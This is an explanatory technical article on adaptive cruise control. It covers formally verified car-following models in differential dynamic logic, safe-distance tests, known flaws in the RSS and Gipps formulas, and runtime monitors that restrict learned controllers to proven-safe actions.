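# Formally verified car-following models as safety constraints on learned adaptive cruise control

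## The task, the learner and what a proof can promise

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that automatically adjusts a car's speed to keep a distance from the car ahead. Engineers normally write its control rule by hand. A computer can also learn the rule by trial and error, and a learned rule can balance aims that are hard to write down, such as comfort and energy use. But nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network how it will behave in traffic situations that were not in its training. One answer is to let the learned rule drive but restrict it to actions that a machine-checked proof has shown to be collision-free. The proof applies to a model of the cars, which consists of a few equations for their motion and bounds on how hard they brake and accelerate. Whether it also protects real cars depends on how well the model fits them.

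### The driving task

The controlled car is the follower, and the car directly ahead in its lane is the leader. The follower's driver sets a cruising speed and a time gap, which is the number of seconds the follower needs to cover the distance to the leader. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres. Adaptive cruise control holds the set speed until it detects a slower leader, then slows down and follows at the chosen gap.

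*Intelligent transport systems* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes ACC as lengthwise control on highways. It separates systems that work over the full speed range from those that work over only part of it. The standard's control loop takes in the distance to the leader, the follower's own motion and the driver's use of the controls, and outputs a demand for acceleration or braking. ISO lists returning control to the driver as one safe reaction when the system detects a fault.

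Automatic emergency braking may share sensors and brakes with ACC, but it acts only when a collision is close, and then brakes hard, whereas ACC acts continuously and mostly gently. The formal models blur this distinction. They let the ACC controller use the follower's full braking capacity and require it, unlike a production ACC, to avoid every collision without a second system or an attentive driver as backup.

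### Learning by crashing

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its choices to collect more reward. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* applies it to nearly the simplest possible car-following task. The agent observes a state, made up of the distance between the two cars and their relative speed. It can then brake with a fixed force, accelerate with a fixed force, or hold the relative speed. After each action it receives a reward, a number that the designer chooses. A designer might give one point for each second near the desired gap and subtract a thousand for a collision. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

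Fulton and Platzer trained their agent by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the reward the agent will collect by taking that action and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, the program corrects the entry for the pair the agent has just tried. So the entry for "accelerate, ten metres behind and closing fast" drops only after the agent has done exactly that and either hit the car ahead or reached a state whose entries already reflect a crash. Learning from crashes takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a road it would wreck cars and injure or kill people.

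Crashing many times in training does not guarantee that an agent learns to avoid crashes, either. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer ran the plain Q-learning policy from all 12,848 starting states in which hard enough braking could still prevent a collision, and it crashed from 10,492 of them. After only 1,000 steps it had crashed from 10,644, so a hundred times as much training reduced the count by only 152. They describe their Q-learning as naive, and a better algorithm would probably do much better on so small a problem, so these figures do not indicate how often learned controllers crash in general.

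Rare events make this worse. The most important event for a follower is a leader braking as hard as it can, which seldom happens in ordinary traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that it happens on one trip in 10,000. An agent that trains on 1,000 trips then has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. If it never does, arbitrary initial values will determine its action when a leader does brake that hard. The designer can make simulated leaders brake hard more often, but must then guess which combinations of speed, distance and timing to include.

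The same events are also rare in road tests of the finished policy. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that a purely statistical case for the safety of self-driving cars needs an unrealistic amount of evidence, and that even a slight modification requires recertifying the whole system. A proof does not depend on observing the rare events.

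### A car that must stop before a line

A one-car example that Fulton and colleagues use for teaching illustrates this kind of proof. A car at position x with speed v approaches a stop line at position m. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds.

The acceleration changes in jumps, when the controller decides. Position and speed change smoothly in between. A hybrid program is a small formal program that combines both kinds of change, discrete decisions and differential equations for motion. For this car it reads:

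`( (a := −b ∪ (?G; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

The part before the first differential equation is the control decision. The sign ∪ marks a choice between setting the acceleration a to −b and testing the condition G, then setting a to A if G holds. A run that fails a test is discarded. Then a clock t starts at zero and the car moves. Position changes at the rate v and speed at the rate a, and the motion must stop before the car rolls backwards or the clock passes ε. The star repeats the whole cycle zero or more times.

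Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving what holds after every possible run of a hybrid program. Square brackets around a program carry the meaning "after every run of". With the program above in the brackets, the safety claim is:

`v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [program] x ≤ m`

The formula means that if the car starts with enough room to stop, is not rolling backwards and has working brakes, it will not pass the line, no matter how many decisions the controller makes, which permitted action it takes each time, or how long the car moves between decisions, up to ε. The car-following proofs likewise show that if the initial condition holds, the system is safe after every run of control followed by motion, repeated any number of times. A, b and ε stand for any values that meet the stated conditions, so one proof covers both a lorry and a sports car.

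The condition G comes from school physics. Accelerating at A for ε seconds takes the car vε + Aε²/2 metres forward and raises its speed to v + Aε. From that speed it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b metres to stop. The two distances together must fit into m − x, and after some rearranging this is

`G: 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)`

A car travelling at 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s can stop within 40 metres. It may accelerate only if the line is at least 54.35 metres away, because it might gain speed for half a second before it can next brake. Between those distances, it must brake immediately.

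An engineer who forgets such a condition soon finds out, because the proof fails. In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) take a similar stop-sign car and delete the test on acceleration. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL, then cannot finish the proof, and one of the formulas it fails to prove is, after some algebra, the missing braking condition. It also produces a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the sign, at speed 986, accelerates and is 75.79 units beyond it a tenth of a time unit later. No real car does this, but the model doesn't limit speed, and a proof has to cover everything the model allows.

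### The envelope and the invariant

The control envelope is the set of actions that the proof permits in each state, and any controller may choose from it. For the stop-line car, braking is always in the envelope, and accelerating is in it when G holds. Quesel and colleagues widen the envelope so that whenever G holds, the controller may pick any acceleration from full braking up to A. This is still safe because G already accounts for the worst of these choices.

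A controller that brakes at every opportunity stays inside the safety envelope but never reaches the stop line. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes the envelope as an abstraction of every concrete controller, and adds that an actual controller would also have to meet performance criteria. A learner or a person can therefore choose among the actions the envelope permits. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car whose driver may accelerate freely while the verified constraint holds, and whose controller takes over when it does not. Whoever chooses, some action must always be permitted, so the stop-line program allows braking, the fallback action, without a test.

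The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every control cycle, and implies that the car is safe. The invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car can still stop before the line. The simpler condition x ≤ m is too weak, because a car one metre before the line at 20 m/s satisfies it and no controller can keep that car from crossing. The invariant holds at the start because the formula assumes it. It implies safety because v² is never negative, so m − x cannot be negative either. If the controller brakes during a cycle, each metre of travel reduces both sides of the inequality by 2b, so the inequality stays true. If the controller accelerates, G held beforehand, and G ensures that the car can still stop after ε seconds of acceleration. If the cycle is shorter than ε, the car ends it slower and further from the line, so it can still stop.

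After each cycle, the car is again in a state where the same argument applies, so the argument holds for a trip of any length. A simulation of ten thousand trips tests only the starting points and sequences of decisions used in those trips. Mathematical analyses that follow a controller forward for a fixed time cover all the behaviour in that time, but nothing after it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, note that the limit is typically a matter of seconds, whereas the safety of an ACC system must not depend on how long the trip is.

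### Three questions behind the word "verified"

These guarantees depend on the model's assumptions. If a wet road leaves the car with less braking than b, or a decision arrives later than ε, the car may cross the line even though the theorem remains true. The modeller can't simply include everything that affects braking. Quesel and colleagues mention a more realistic description with brake torque, rolling friction and air drag, but it needs five more variables, and the computation needed for the final arithmetic in a proof grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. They instead assume a guaranteed minimum, b, and let the actual braking be anything from there up to a fixed limit. Proofs need simple models like this, and someone still has to find out whether the real car can always brake at b or harder.

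People call a car, a controller or a neural network "verified" without separating three questions: whether the proof is correct, whether the controller stays within the envelope, and whether the model matches the real world.

The software tools KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X largely ensure that a proof is correct, by using fixed rules to break the claim into small steps until only arithmetic remains. A more serious worry is a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, built a controller that checks only whether one more cycle of full acceleration would carry the car past an obstacle. It ignores the distance the car then needs to stop. Their model lets the obstacle appear anywhere from which the car can still brake in time, which seems fair, since no controller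 could avoid an obstacle that appeared any closer. But a car that starts at rest one metre from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second travels 0.9 metres and reaches 1.8 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.1 metres, it would have to brake at about 16 m/s², while the model assumes braking of 3 m/s².

KeYmaera X proved this controller safe because the assumption about the obstacle rules out every run in which the obstacle stays where it was at the next cycle. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has moved out of the way. Selvaraj and colleagues propose two checks for this kind of error. First, the invariant should be strong enough that an obstacle can stay put without violating the model's assumptions. Second, if the proof still succeeds after the controller is deleted from the model, the proof doesn't depend on the controller.

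The theorem covers the envelope, but it does not establish whether a trained network controlling the car obeys it. Checking each action while the car drives can settle this, as can a second proof about the network.

A proof made in advance cannot establish that the world behaves as the model assumes, so the best available option is to keep checking as the car drives. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes formulas, derived beforehand from the model, that compare sensor readings at different times with the model's predictions. They can reveal a mismatch only in motion the car has already observed.

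Researchers working on cars have taken up these questions roughly in this order. In 2011 Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved an envelope collision-free for two cars in a lane, then extended the result to any number of cars on a highway, including cars that join, leave and change lanes. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer placed a learner inside an envelope for car following. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues showed how to prove that a trained network keeps to an envelope, using ACC as their running example. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They found many unsafe actions in trained networks and a mismatch between a simulator and its own specification.

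## The verified model of one car following another

A car approaching a stop line has to stop before a fixed point, but when it follows another car, that point depends on what the car ahead does next. In their 2011 model, Loos and colleagues place the stop line where the car ahead would come to rest if it immediately braked as hard as it could.

### The program, line by line

The model tracks the position, speed and acceleration of the follower (x_f, v_f and a_f) and of the leader (x_l, v_l and a_l). The simpler model in which Fulton and Platzer trained their agent has only the distance and relative speed between the cars, so it omits the follower's own speed, which affects its stopping distance. Every car has the same limits. It can accelerate at up to A, and its emergency brake delivers at least b and at most B, with B ≥ b > 0. Loos and colleagues use separate bounds b and B because cars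 cannot all be expected to brake equally hard. The model treats cars as points, but one can account for a car's length by adding it to x_f.

The whole program is a loop:

`( leader; follower; motion )*`

The leader's part reads:

`a_l := *; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A)`

The star after the assignment sign stands for an arbitrary number, and the test limits it to what the leader's brakes and engine can do. This is the only restriction on the leader, so the proof holds even if the leader brakes fully for no reason, speeds up and brakes again. The follower therefore never has to predict what the leader will do.

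The follower chooses among three options:

`(a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ −b)) ∪ (?Safe; a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ A)) ∪ (?(v_f = 0); a_f := 0)`

The follower may always brake, at any rate between b and B. This fallback requires no test, so a driver can also override the controller at any time by braking. If the safe-distance test, Safe, passes, the follower may choose any acceleration from −B to A. If it is stopped, it may stay stopped.

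Without a separate option for standing still, the model would get stuck whenever a stopped follower failed its test. The follower could then only brake, and because the motion has to end before either car rolls backwards, setting a stationary car's acceleration to −b would end it before any time passed. The theorem would still hold, but only because nothing more could happen. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty controller passed its proof for a similar reason.

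The last part moves both cars:

`t := 0; {x_f′ = v_f, v_f′ = a_f, x_l′ = v_l, v_l′ = a_l, t′ = 1 & v_f ≥ 0 ∧ v_l ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}`

Both cars keep their chosen accelerations until the next decision. That decision may come sooner than ε, so the model allows for irregular sensor updates. The bound ε has to cover the whole delay between an event on the road and the follower's response, including the time that the sensors, computer and brakes need. Loos and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the car reaches the acceleration as soon as the controller sets it.

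### The safe-distance test

The test has to be strict enough for the worst cycle that can follow it. In that cycle the leader starts braking at B just as the follower decides to accelerate at A, and the follower finds out only ε seconds later. Like the stop-line car, it has by then travelled εv_f + Aε²/2 metres and needs another (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplying out the square gives

`(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)`

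so the follower comes to rest at its present position plus these two distances. The leader, braking at B, comes to rest v_l²/(2B) metres from where it is now. The follower must stop short of that place, which gives the test:

`Safe:  x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)`

On the left, v_f²/(2b) is the distance the follower would need to stop if it braked immediately. The expression Aε²/2 + εv_f is the distance it covers before it can react. This is multiplied by A/b + 1, where the 1 counts that distance itself and A/b adds the extra braking distance needed because of the speed gained before reacting. Dividing the stop-line car's condition G by 2b gives the same formula, with a line at m in place of the leader's stopping point.

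Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², and the follower decides every tenth of a second. The follower needs 900/12 = 75 metres to stop and the leader needs 900/16 = 56.25 metres, so the follower would travel 18.75 metres farther even if both braked at the same instant. If the follower instead accelerates until its next decision, it covers 3.01 metres in that tenth of a second, and braking off the 0.2 m/s it gains adds about one metre. The gap must therefore exceed 22.8 metres.

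| Follower, leader (m/s) | b, B (m/s²) | ε (s) | Difference in stopping distance (m) | Cost of the delay (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 6, 8 | 0.1 | 18.75 | 4.01 | 22.8 |
| 30, 30 | 6, 8 | 0.5 | 18.75 | 20.33 | 39.1 |
| 30, 30 | 6, 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.01 | 4.0 |
| 30, 20 | 6, 8 | 0.1 | 50 | 4.01 | 54.0 |

With a short delay, most of the required distance comes from the assumption that the leader may have better brakes. If the modeller assumes equal brakes, the distance falls by 18.75 metres and the follower may accelerate four metres behind a car at motorway speed, a gap of 0.13 seconds. The brake term grows with the square of the speed, so at 15 m/s it is only 4.7 metres. The delay adds about four metres per tenth of a second at 30 m/s, and this amount grows roughly in proportion to the speed. With ε = 0.5, the delay term at 30 m/s is larger than the brake term.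 The required distance is then 39.1 metres, still less than the 45 metres given by a time gap setting of 1.5 seconds, so a follower at its normal distance would pass the test.

If the follower is allowed to accelerate at A for the whole cycle, no shorter distance guarantees safety. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an industrial rule with the same distance formula. From any smaller starting gap, the worst case can end in a collision.

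The test is wasteful in a different way, because it is all or nothing. With ε = 0.5 seconds, a follower between 18.75 and 39.1 metres behind the leader fails the test and must brake at 6 m/s² or harder, which is emergency braking. If the follower held its speed for that half second, the same calculation would require 33.75 metres, and if it braked at 3 m/s², about 26.1 metres. A test that used the controller's proposed acceleration could permit these milder actions.

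### Why the stopping points stay in order

The safe-distance test looks one cycle ahead, for a follower that is about to choose freely. The invariant describes the present state:

`x_f < x_l ∧ x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B) ∧ v_f ≥ 0 ∧ v_l ≥ 0`

The formula is true when the follower is behind the leader and would also stop behind it if both cars braked now, the follower at b and the leader at B. Loos and colleagues proved that if this formula holds at the start, it holds after every run of the program. Because the motion may end at any moment up to ε, this covers every moment, including those between two decisions.

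The invariant survives because the follower has to stop before the leader's stopping point, and that point never moves toward the follower. The follower's own stopping point is x_f + v_f²/(2b). The first term grows at the rate v_f and the second changes at the rate v_f·a_f/b, so the stopping point moves at v_f(1 + a_f/b). By the same calculation, the leader's stopping point moves at v_l(1 + a_l/B), which is never negative because a_l is never below −B. The point stays still when the leader brakes as hard as it can, and otherwise moves further away from the follower.

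If the follower brakes at b or harder, or stands still, its stopping point doesn't advance and the order is preserved. If it chooses its acceleration freely, each metre it drives moves its stopping point forward by at most 1 + A/b metres, which is 1.33 metres in the example. In one cycle it drives at most Aε²/2 + εv_f metres, so its stopping point advances by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f), which equals the margin in the test.

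The cars stay in order because their stopping points do. Suppose the cars touched. At the first moment of contact, x_f equals x_l, and the gap has just closed, so the follower is at least as fast as the leader. It also brakes no harder, because b is at most B, so it needs at least as much road to stop. Its stopping point would then be level with the leader's or beyond it, which the invariant rules out.

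Loos and colleagues took a longer route in the theorem prover KeYmaera. They split the leader's choice into braking, coasting and accelerating, combined each of these with the follower's options, and split the free option again in the same way, which makes fifteen cases. In the most dangerous case, the leader brakes at B while the follower accelerates at A. For this case they had to supply an intermediate formula by hand. The formula is the safe-distance test with the elapsed time t in place of ε, and it follows from the original test because t never exceeds ε. KeYmaera then needed only some help in simplifying the arithmetic to finish the case. The milder cases follow because a leader that brakes less hard or a follower that accelerates less leaves more room.

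### When the follower has the better brakes

The argument about contact used the condition B ≥ b. Without it, two cars can collide although their stopping points are in perfect order.

A follower that can brake harder than the vehicle ahead can pass the safe-distance test and still crash. For example, a follower with b = 8 is travelling at 28 m/s, six metres behind a lorry that is travelling at 20 m/s and cannot brake harder than B = 4. If both brake now, the follower needs 49 metres to stop and the lorry 50. The lorry's stopping point is therefore 56 metres from the follower's present position, seven metres beyond where the follower would stop. But the follower is closing at 8 m/s, and its better brakes reduce that by only 4 m/s every second. After one second it has travelled 24 metres and the lorry 18, so the six-metre gap is gone and the follower hits the lorry at 20 m/s while the lorry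 is doing 16. With A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the test compares 52.5 metres with 56 and would even have allowed the follower to accelerate.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this flaw in the RSS formula. The formula assumes that the cars are closest when both have stopped. But if the follower has better brakes, its calculated position can be ahead of the leader's during braking, which means a collision, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. The Gipps model, which is widely used to simulate human driving, has the same flaw. In *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (2019), a simulated follower that brakes harder than the rate assumed for its leader hits the leader, although it would have stopped well short of the leader's final position.

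A lemma in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) identifies when it is enough to check only the gap at the start and the gap at standstill. This is enough when the follower brakes no harder than the leader. It is also enough when the follower brakes harder but stops later, because the follower is then faster throughout and the gap only shrinks. The check can miss a collision when the follower starts faster, brakes harder and stops sooner. This is the case for the car behind the lorry, which would stop after 3.5 seconds, while the lorry would take 5.

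Koopman and colleagues correct the formula with a separate calculation for the moment when the two speeds are equal, which is when the gap is smallest. For the car and the lorry this gives eight metres, ignoring the delay. A cruder fix is to enter a lower b than the brakes can deliver. This is sound, because braking harder than b only shortens the follower's stopping distance. But with b = 4, the follower's calculated stopping distance doubles to 98 metres, and the invariant requires a gap of more than 48 metres when a little over eight would be enough. The 2011 model avoids the problem by using one range of braking for all cars. Any leader may then have brakes as good as the best follower's, which results in the longer following distance in the table.

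### Any number of cars

Most cars in a motorway lane follow one car and lead another. One concern is that a car could be caught between one slowing down ahead and one speeding up behind. Another is that reaction delays could add up along the line until a car far back has no room left.

The two-car theorem already covers most of the case of a whole lane of cars, because it allows the leader any acceleration between −B and A, whether or not the leader is itself following another car. Loos and colleagues give every car the same controller, which reads only the position and speed of the car directly ahead and sets only its own acceleration. The controllers therefore cannot interfere with each other, and the two-car theorem applies separately to each car and its leader. This requires every car to identify the car directly ahead and get accurate data about it within ε. Delays don't accumulate,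 because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever its leader does.

If each car in a lane is safely behind the one directly ahead, it is also safely behind every car further ahead. Car 1 can stop before the point where car 2 would stop under its hardest braking. That point is no further along than where car 2 would stop under its weakest braking, again because B ≥ b, and there car 2 would still be short of car 3's stopping point. The same argument applies to each car further ahead.

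Loos and colleagues model lane changes by letting cars appear in a lane and disappear from it. When a car leaves, the lane it leaves stays safe because the car behind it was already safely behind the next one. A car may enter only if it is safely behind its new leader and its new follower is safely behind it, as the invariant requires. With the earlier braking values and every car at 30 m/s, the entering car needs more than 18.75 metres both in front and behind. If it enters at 20 m/s ahead of a car doing 30 m/s, the gap behind it must be more than 50 metres.

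The order of steps in the program makes these figures somewhat optimistic. Cars appear at the beginning of a cycle, and all controllers decide before any time passes. A real follower may have decided to accelerate just before the other car pulled in, and may keep accelerating for up to ε. To be safe, the newcomer would then have to leave the full distance the test requires, which at 30 m/s and ε = 0.5 is 39.1 metres instead of 18.75. A human driver who cuts in may leave less than either distance.

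With several lanes, the model records which lanes each car occupies. A car changing lanes appears in the new lane when it starts to move over and disappears from the old one when it has left it completely, so it counts as being in both lanes during the change. The lanes affect one another only through these appearances and disappearances, so the single-lane result applies to each of them. In the verified model, a merging car must find a gap that is already large enough. This rule also prevents a conflict that can arise in systems where merging cars ask others to make room. If two cars merge at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car may be asked both to slow down and to speed up.

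The two-car theorem has a proof checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera. KeYmaera could not express systems with an unlimited number of cars, so the extension from two cars to a highway was proved formally by hand, as Renshaw, Loos and Platzer acknowledge in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*. They built a new prover, KeYmaeraD, and used it to produce the first machine-checked proof for arbitrarily many cars, which was also simpler than the manual one. This proof covers a single lane that cars may join and leave. A learned controller that follows one leader needs only the two-car result, which is the best supported.

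### A stop-and-go design

The 2011 model defines which actions are safe, but it has no cruising speed or time gap, so it could not work as a cruise control. In *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, Vakili, Singh and colleagues set out to verify a system closer to a product, which works from standstill up to the driver's chosen speed.

They began with an abstract model in which the follower must brake at full force when the gap is at or below the critical distance, and may otherwise do anything its engine and brakes allow. The critical distance has the same form as in the 2011 test, including the margin for the delay, but both cars share a single braking value B. The stopping-distance term is therefore (v_f² − v_l²)/(2B), which is zero at equal speeds, as in the third row of the table. Vakili and colleagues acknowledge that a range of braking values is more realistic, since a car may not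 reach full braking force on a wet road.

They then divided the unrestricted part into two modes. In cruise mode the system holds the set speed. In follow mode it approaches a slower leader, matches its speed and keeps the chosen time gap. A third mode, full braking, is for emergencies such as a car cutting in. KeYmaera proved both the abstract and the detailed model free of collisions, provided the cars start far enough apart. The proof assumes a sensor with unlimited range and doesn't rule out rapid switching between modes.

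For cars with different brakes, Vakili and colleagues suggest calculating the two stopping distances separately and treating a negative difference as zero. Their verified models do not include this variant, and it fails in the lorry example. The difference there is 49 − 50, which counts as zero, so the required gap is just the 3.5-metre margin for a delay of 0.1 seconds. At a gap of six metres, the controller would still be free to choose, although even immediate full braking would end in a collision.

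They also criticise the 2011 car for remaining stationary once it has stopped, but the program doesn't require that. Standing still is one option among several, and the follower may accelerate when the leader drives off and the test passes. Their own model, however, has no way for the follower to stand still inside the critical distance. With A = 2, B = 6 and ε = 0.5, a follower at rest less than 33 centimetres behind a stationary leader must apply full braking, and the model then allows no time to pass. The 2011 program prevents this by including the option to stand still.

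An early version of Vakili and colleagues' detailed model required the follower to decelerate whenever it was in follow mode and faster than its leader. In simulation, their own controller broke this rule. Part of its output depends on errors accumulated in the past, so the follower briefly kept accelerating after the leader had begun to slow down. They changed the model to allow any acceleration outside the critical distance. The proof still held, because collision avoidance depends only on the critical distance and the full braking inside it. It therefore applies to any controller an engineer uses in the other two modes.

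## Turning the proof into checks that run in the car

The car-following theorem applies to a real car only as long as the car's behavior matches a possible run of the verified program. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive a formula from the program for checking this while the car drives.

A useful check has to fail while the follower can still stop. A collision check fails only after the cars have collided. A check of the invariant fails earlier, but the proof guarantees that braking at b will work only while the invariant holds, so once the check fails, no proven action is left. ModelPlex therefore tests whether the program could have led from the state before a step to the state after it.

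### From two states to plain arithmetic

Fulton and Platzer illustrate the result with a car that has no brakes. It has a position p and a speed v, and at each decision it either accelerates at A or coasts:

`( (a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a} )*`

The theorem about this car is only that it never rolls backwards, but its monitors are short enough to write out. Let p, v and a be the values before a step, p⁺, v⁺ and a⁺ the values after it, and t⁺ the time the step took. A dL formula can express that the program leads from the old values to the new ones:

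`⟨program⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺)`

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run of". A safety proof has to cover every run, but a monitor only has to check that at least one run matches what the car did.

A computer in the car could not evaluate this formula quickly, because it would have to search through repetitions and choices and solve differential equations. The theorem prover does that work in advance. It removes the star, since the loop can do whatever a single pass through it can do. It turns the choice ∪ into "or". It replaces the differential equations by their solution, in which the speed after some time T is v + aT and the position is p + vT + aT²/2. The car's clock has measured how long the step took, so the prover can put t⁺ in place of T. This leaves the model monitor:

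`t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ (a⁺ = A ∨ a⁺ = 0) ∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ p⁺ = p + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2`

An ordinary proof would have to show that this formula is always true, which is impossible because its truth depends on what the car actually did. ModelPlex collects the parts that can't be proved, and the car's computer checks them using measured numbers.

The controller monitor covers only the decision, so the prover stops before the motion. It may do this because the model allows a motion that lasts no time at all. The result is:

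`p⁺ = p ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ (a⁺ = A ∨ a⁺ = 0)`

The first two conditions look superfluous, but without them a faulty controller that overwrote the measured speed could pass.

Suppose A is 2 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The controller monitor accepts accelerations of 2 and 0 but rejects 1, because 1 is not one of the program's choices. If the car accelerates at 2 for half a second, the model monitor checks that its speed is 21 m/s and that it has travelled 10.25 metres. For a program with a time limit, such as the car-following one, the model monitor also requires t⁺ ≤ ε, so it detects late decisions.

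Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state the theorem covers, and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, then the system is safe at each measurement. The car's computer can evaluate the monitors' formulas quickly, because the work grows only in proportion to their length. For the 2011 car-following model of Loos and colleagues, the controller monitor contains 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and KeYmaera X derived it in 3.3 seconds. An earlier version of the method shortened the formula with unverified software, then took more than 1,000 seconds to check that the result was still correct.

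### The car-following test as a monitor

For the follower's decision in the 2011 program, the same steps turn the three options into three alternatives:

`(−B ≤ a_f⁺ ≤ −b) ∨ (Safe ∧ −B ≤ a_f⁺ ≤ A) ∨ (v_f = 0 ∧ a_f⁺ = 0)`

Here a_f⁺ is the acceleration the controller proposes, and Safe is the safe-distance test applied to the current measurements. The full formula also requires the controller to leave the positions and speeds unchanged and to reset the clock. The version shown here omits the limits on the leader's acceleration because the follower doesn't choose that acceleration.

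In one example, A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², ε = 0.5 seconds, and the follower travels at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s. If distances are measured from the follower's current position, the left side of the safe-distance test is 52.1 metres for stopping plus 17 metres for the delay, or 69.1 metres. The right side is the gap plus the leader's braking distance of 25 metres.

Suppose a learned controller proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². With a gap of 50 metres, the right side is 75 metres, so the test passes and the monitor accepts the action. With a gap of 40 metres, the right side is 65 metres and the test fails. The action is not braking and the follower is not standing still, so the monitor rejects it. The rejection is justified because, if the leader braked at 8 m/s² and the follower accelerated for half a second before braking at 6 m/s², the follower would need 66.8 metres to stop,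 but the leader would stop 65 metres ahead of the follower's starting position.

### False alarms and late alarms

With the same 40-metre gap, the monitor also rejects a proposal to hold the speed constant, although the follower would then need only 64.6 metres. This restriction comes from the program's all-or-nothing test, so a more permissive monitor would first require proving a more permissive program.

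A monitor can also be stricter than its program. Some steps in the derivation replace a formula with a stronger one, as when the prover removes the star. The program allows any behavior that satisfies the monitor's formula, but it may also allow behavior that doesn't. For example, a follower that brakes at 6 m/s² from a speed of 2 m/s stops after a third of a second, but the next measurement comes after half a second. A monitor based on a single pass computes a speed of −1 m/s, which the model forbids, and raises an alarm. The program can produce the observed positions and speeds in two passes, by braking to a stop in the first and taking the option to stand still in the second.

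Most false alarms are likely to come from the exact equations in the model monitor. If a headwind keeps the car in the earlier example at 20.9 m/s instead of 21, the monitor raises an alarm even though nothing dangerous has happened. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including expected deviations in the model, for example by letting a sensor reading differ from the true value by up to a fixed amount, and then proving that model safe. The resulting monitor tolerates deviations of that size, but the controller has to be more cautious. A later section covers other problems caused by sensor error.

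Alarms can also come too late, because a model monitor checks only motion that has already happened. In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, a controller regulates the water level in a tank and makes a decision every two seconds. An unexpected inflow begins at second 12, and the monitor detects it at second 14. The tank still has room at that point, so draining it prevents an overflow.

A car may not have that much room. Suppose the follower is travelling at 25 m/s, 45 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s. The safe-distance test passes because the follower needs at most 69.1 metres to stop and has 70 available if the leader brakes at the model's limit of 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² just as the leader starts braking at 9 m/s². Half a second later, the leader has lost 4.5 m/s, more than the 4 m/s possible under the model, and the monitor reports a violation. The follower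 immediately brakes at 6 m/s², but it would stop 69.1 metres from its original position, while the leader stops 67.2 metres from that same point. The follower hits it at about 4.7 m/s.

For such cases Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor. Before the car acts, the monitor checks whether the invariant would still hold at the end of the cycle if the motion deviated from the model by up to a stated bound. If the engineer allows for 1 m/s² of extra braking by the leader, the monitor rejects the acceleration, because the follower's stopping point could be at 69.1 metres and the leader's at 68.9. The engineer has to supply the bound, and without one no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor for the water tank but not for the car-following model.

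### Replacing the action, and proving the code

The simplest way to handle a rejected action is to replace it with the fallback action. In the example with the 40-metre gap, the proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² is replaced by braking at 6 m/s². This is safe because the invariant requires a gap of only 27.1 metres at these speeds. The learned controller can be a neural network, a table or even badly written software, because the monitor needs nothing from it except its output.

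Overwriting the controller's chosen action also discards its alternatives. Prebet and colleagues point out that neural networks often rank several actions, and that the second choice may be safe when the first is not. Choosing the highest-ranked permitted action avoids needless emergency braking. The same idea can restrict a learner during training, as the next section explains.

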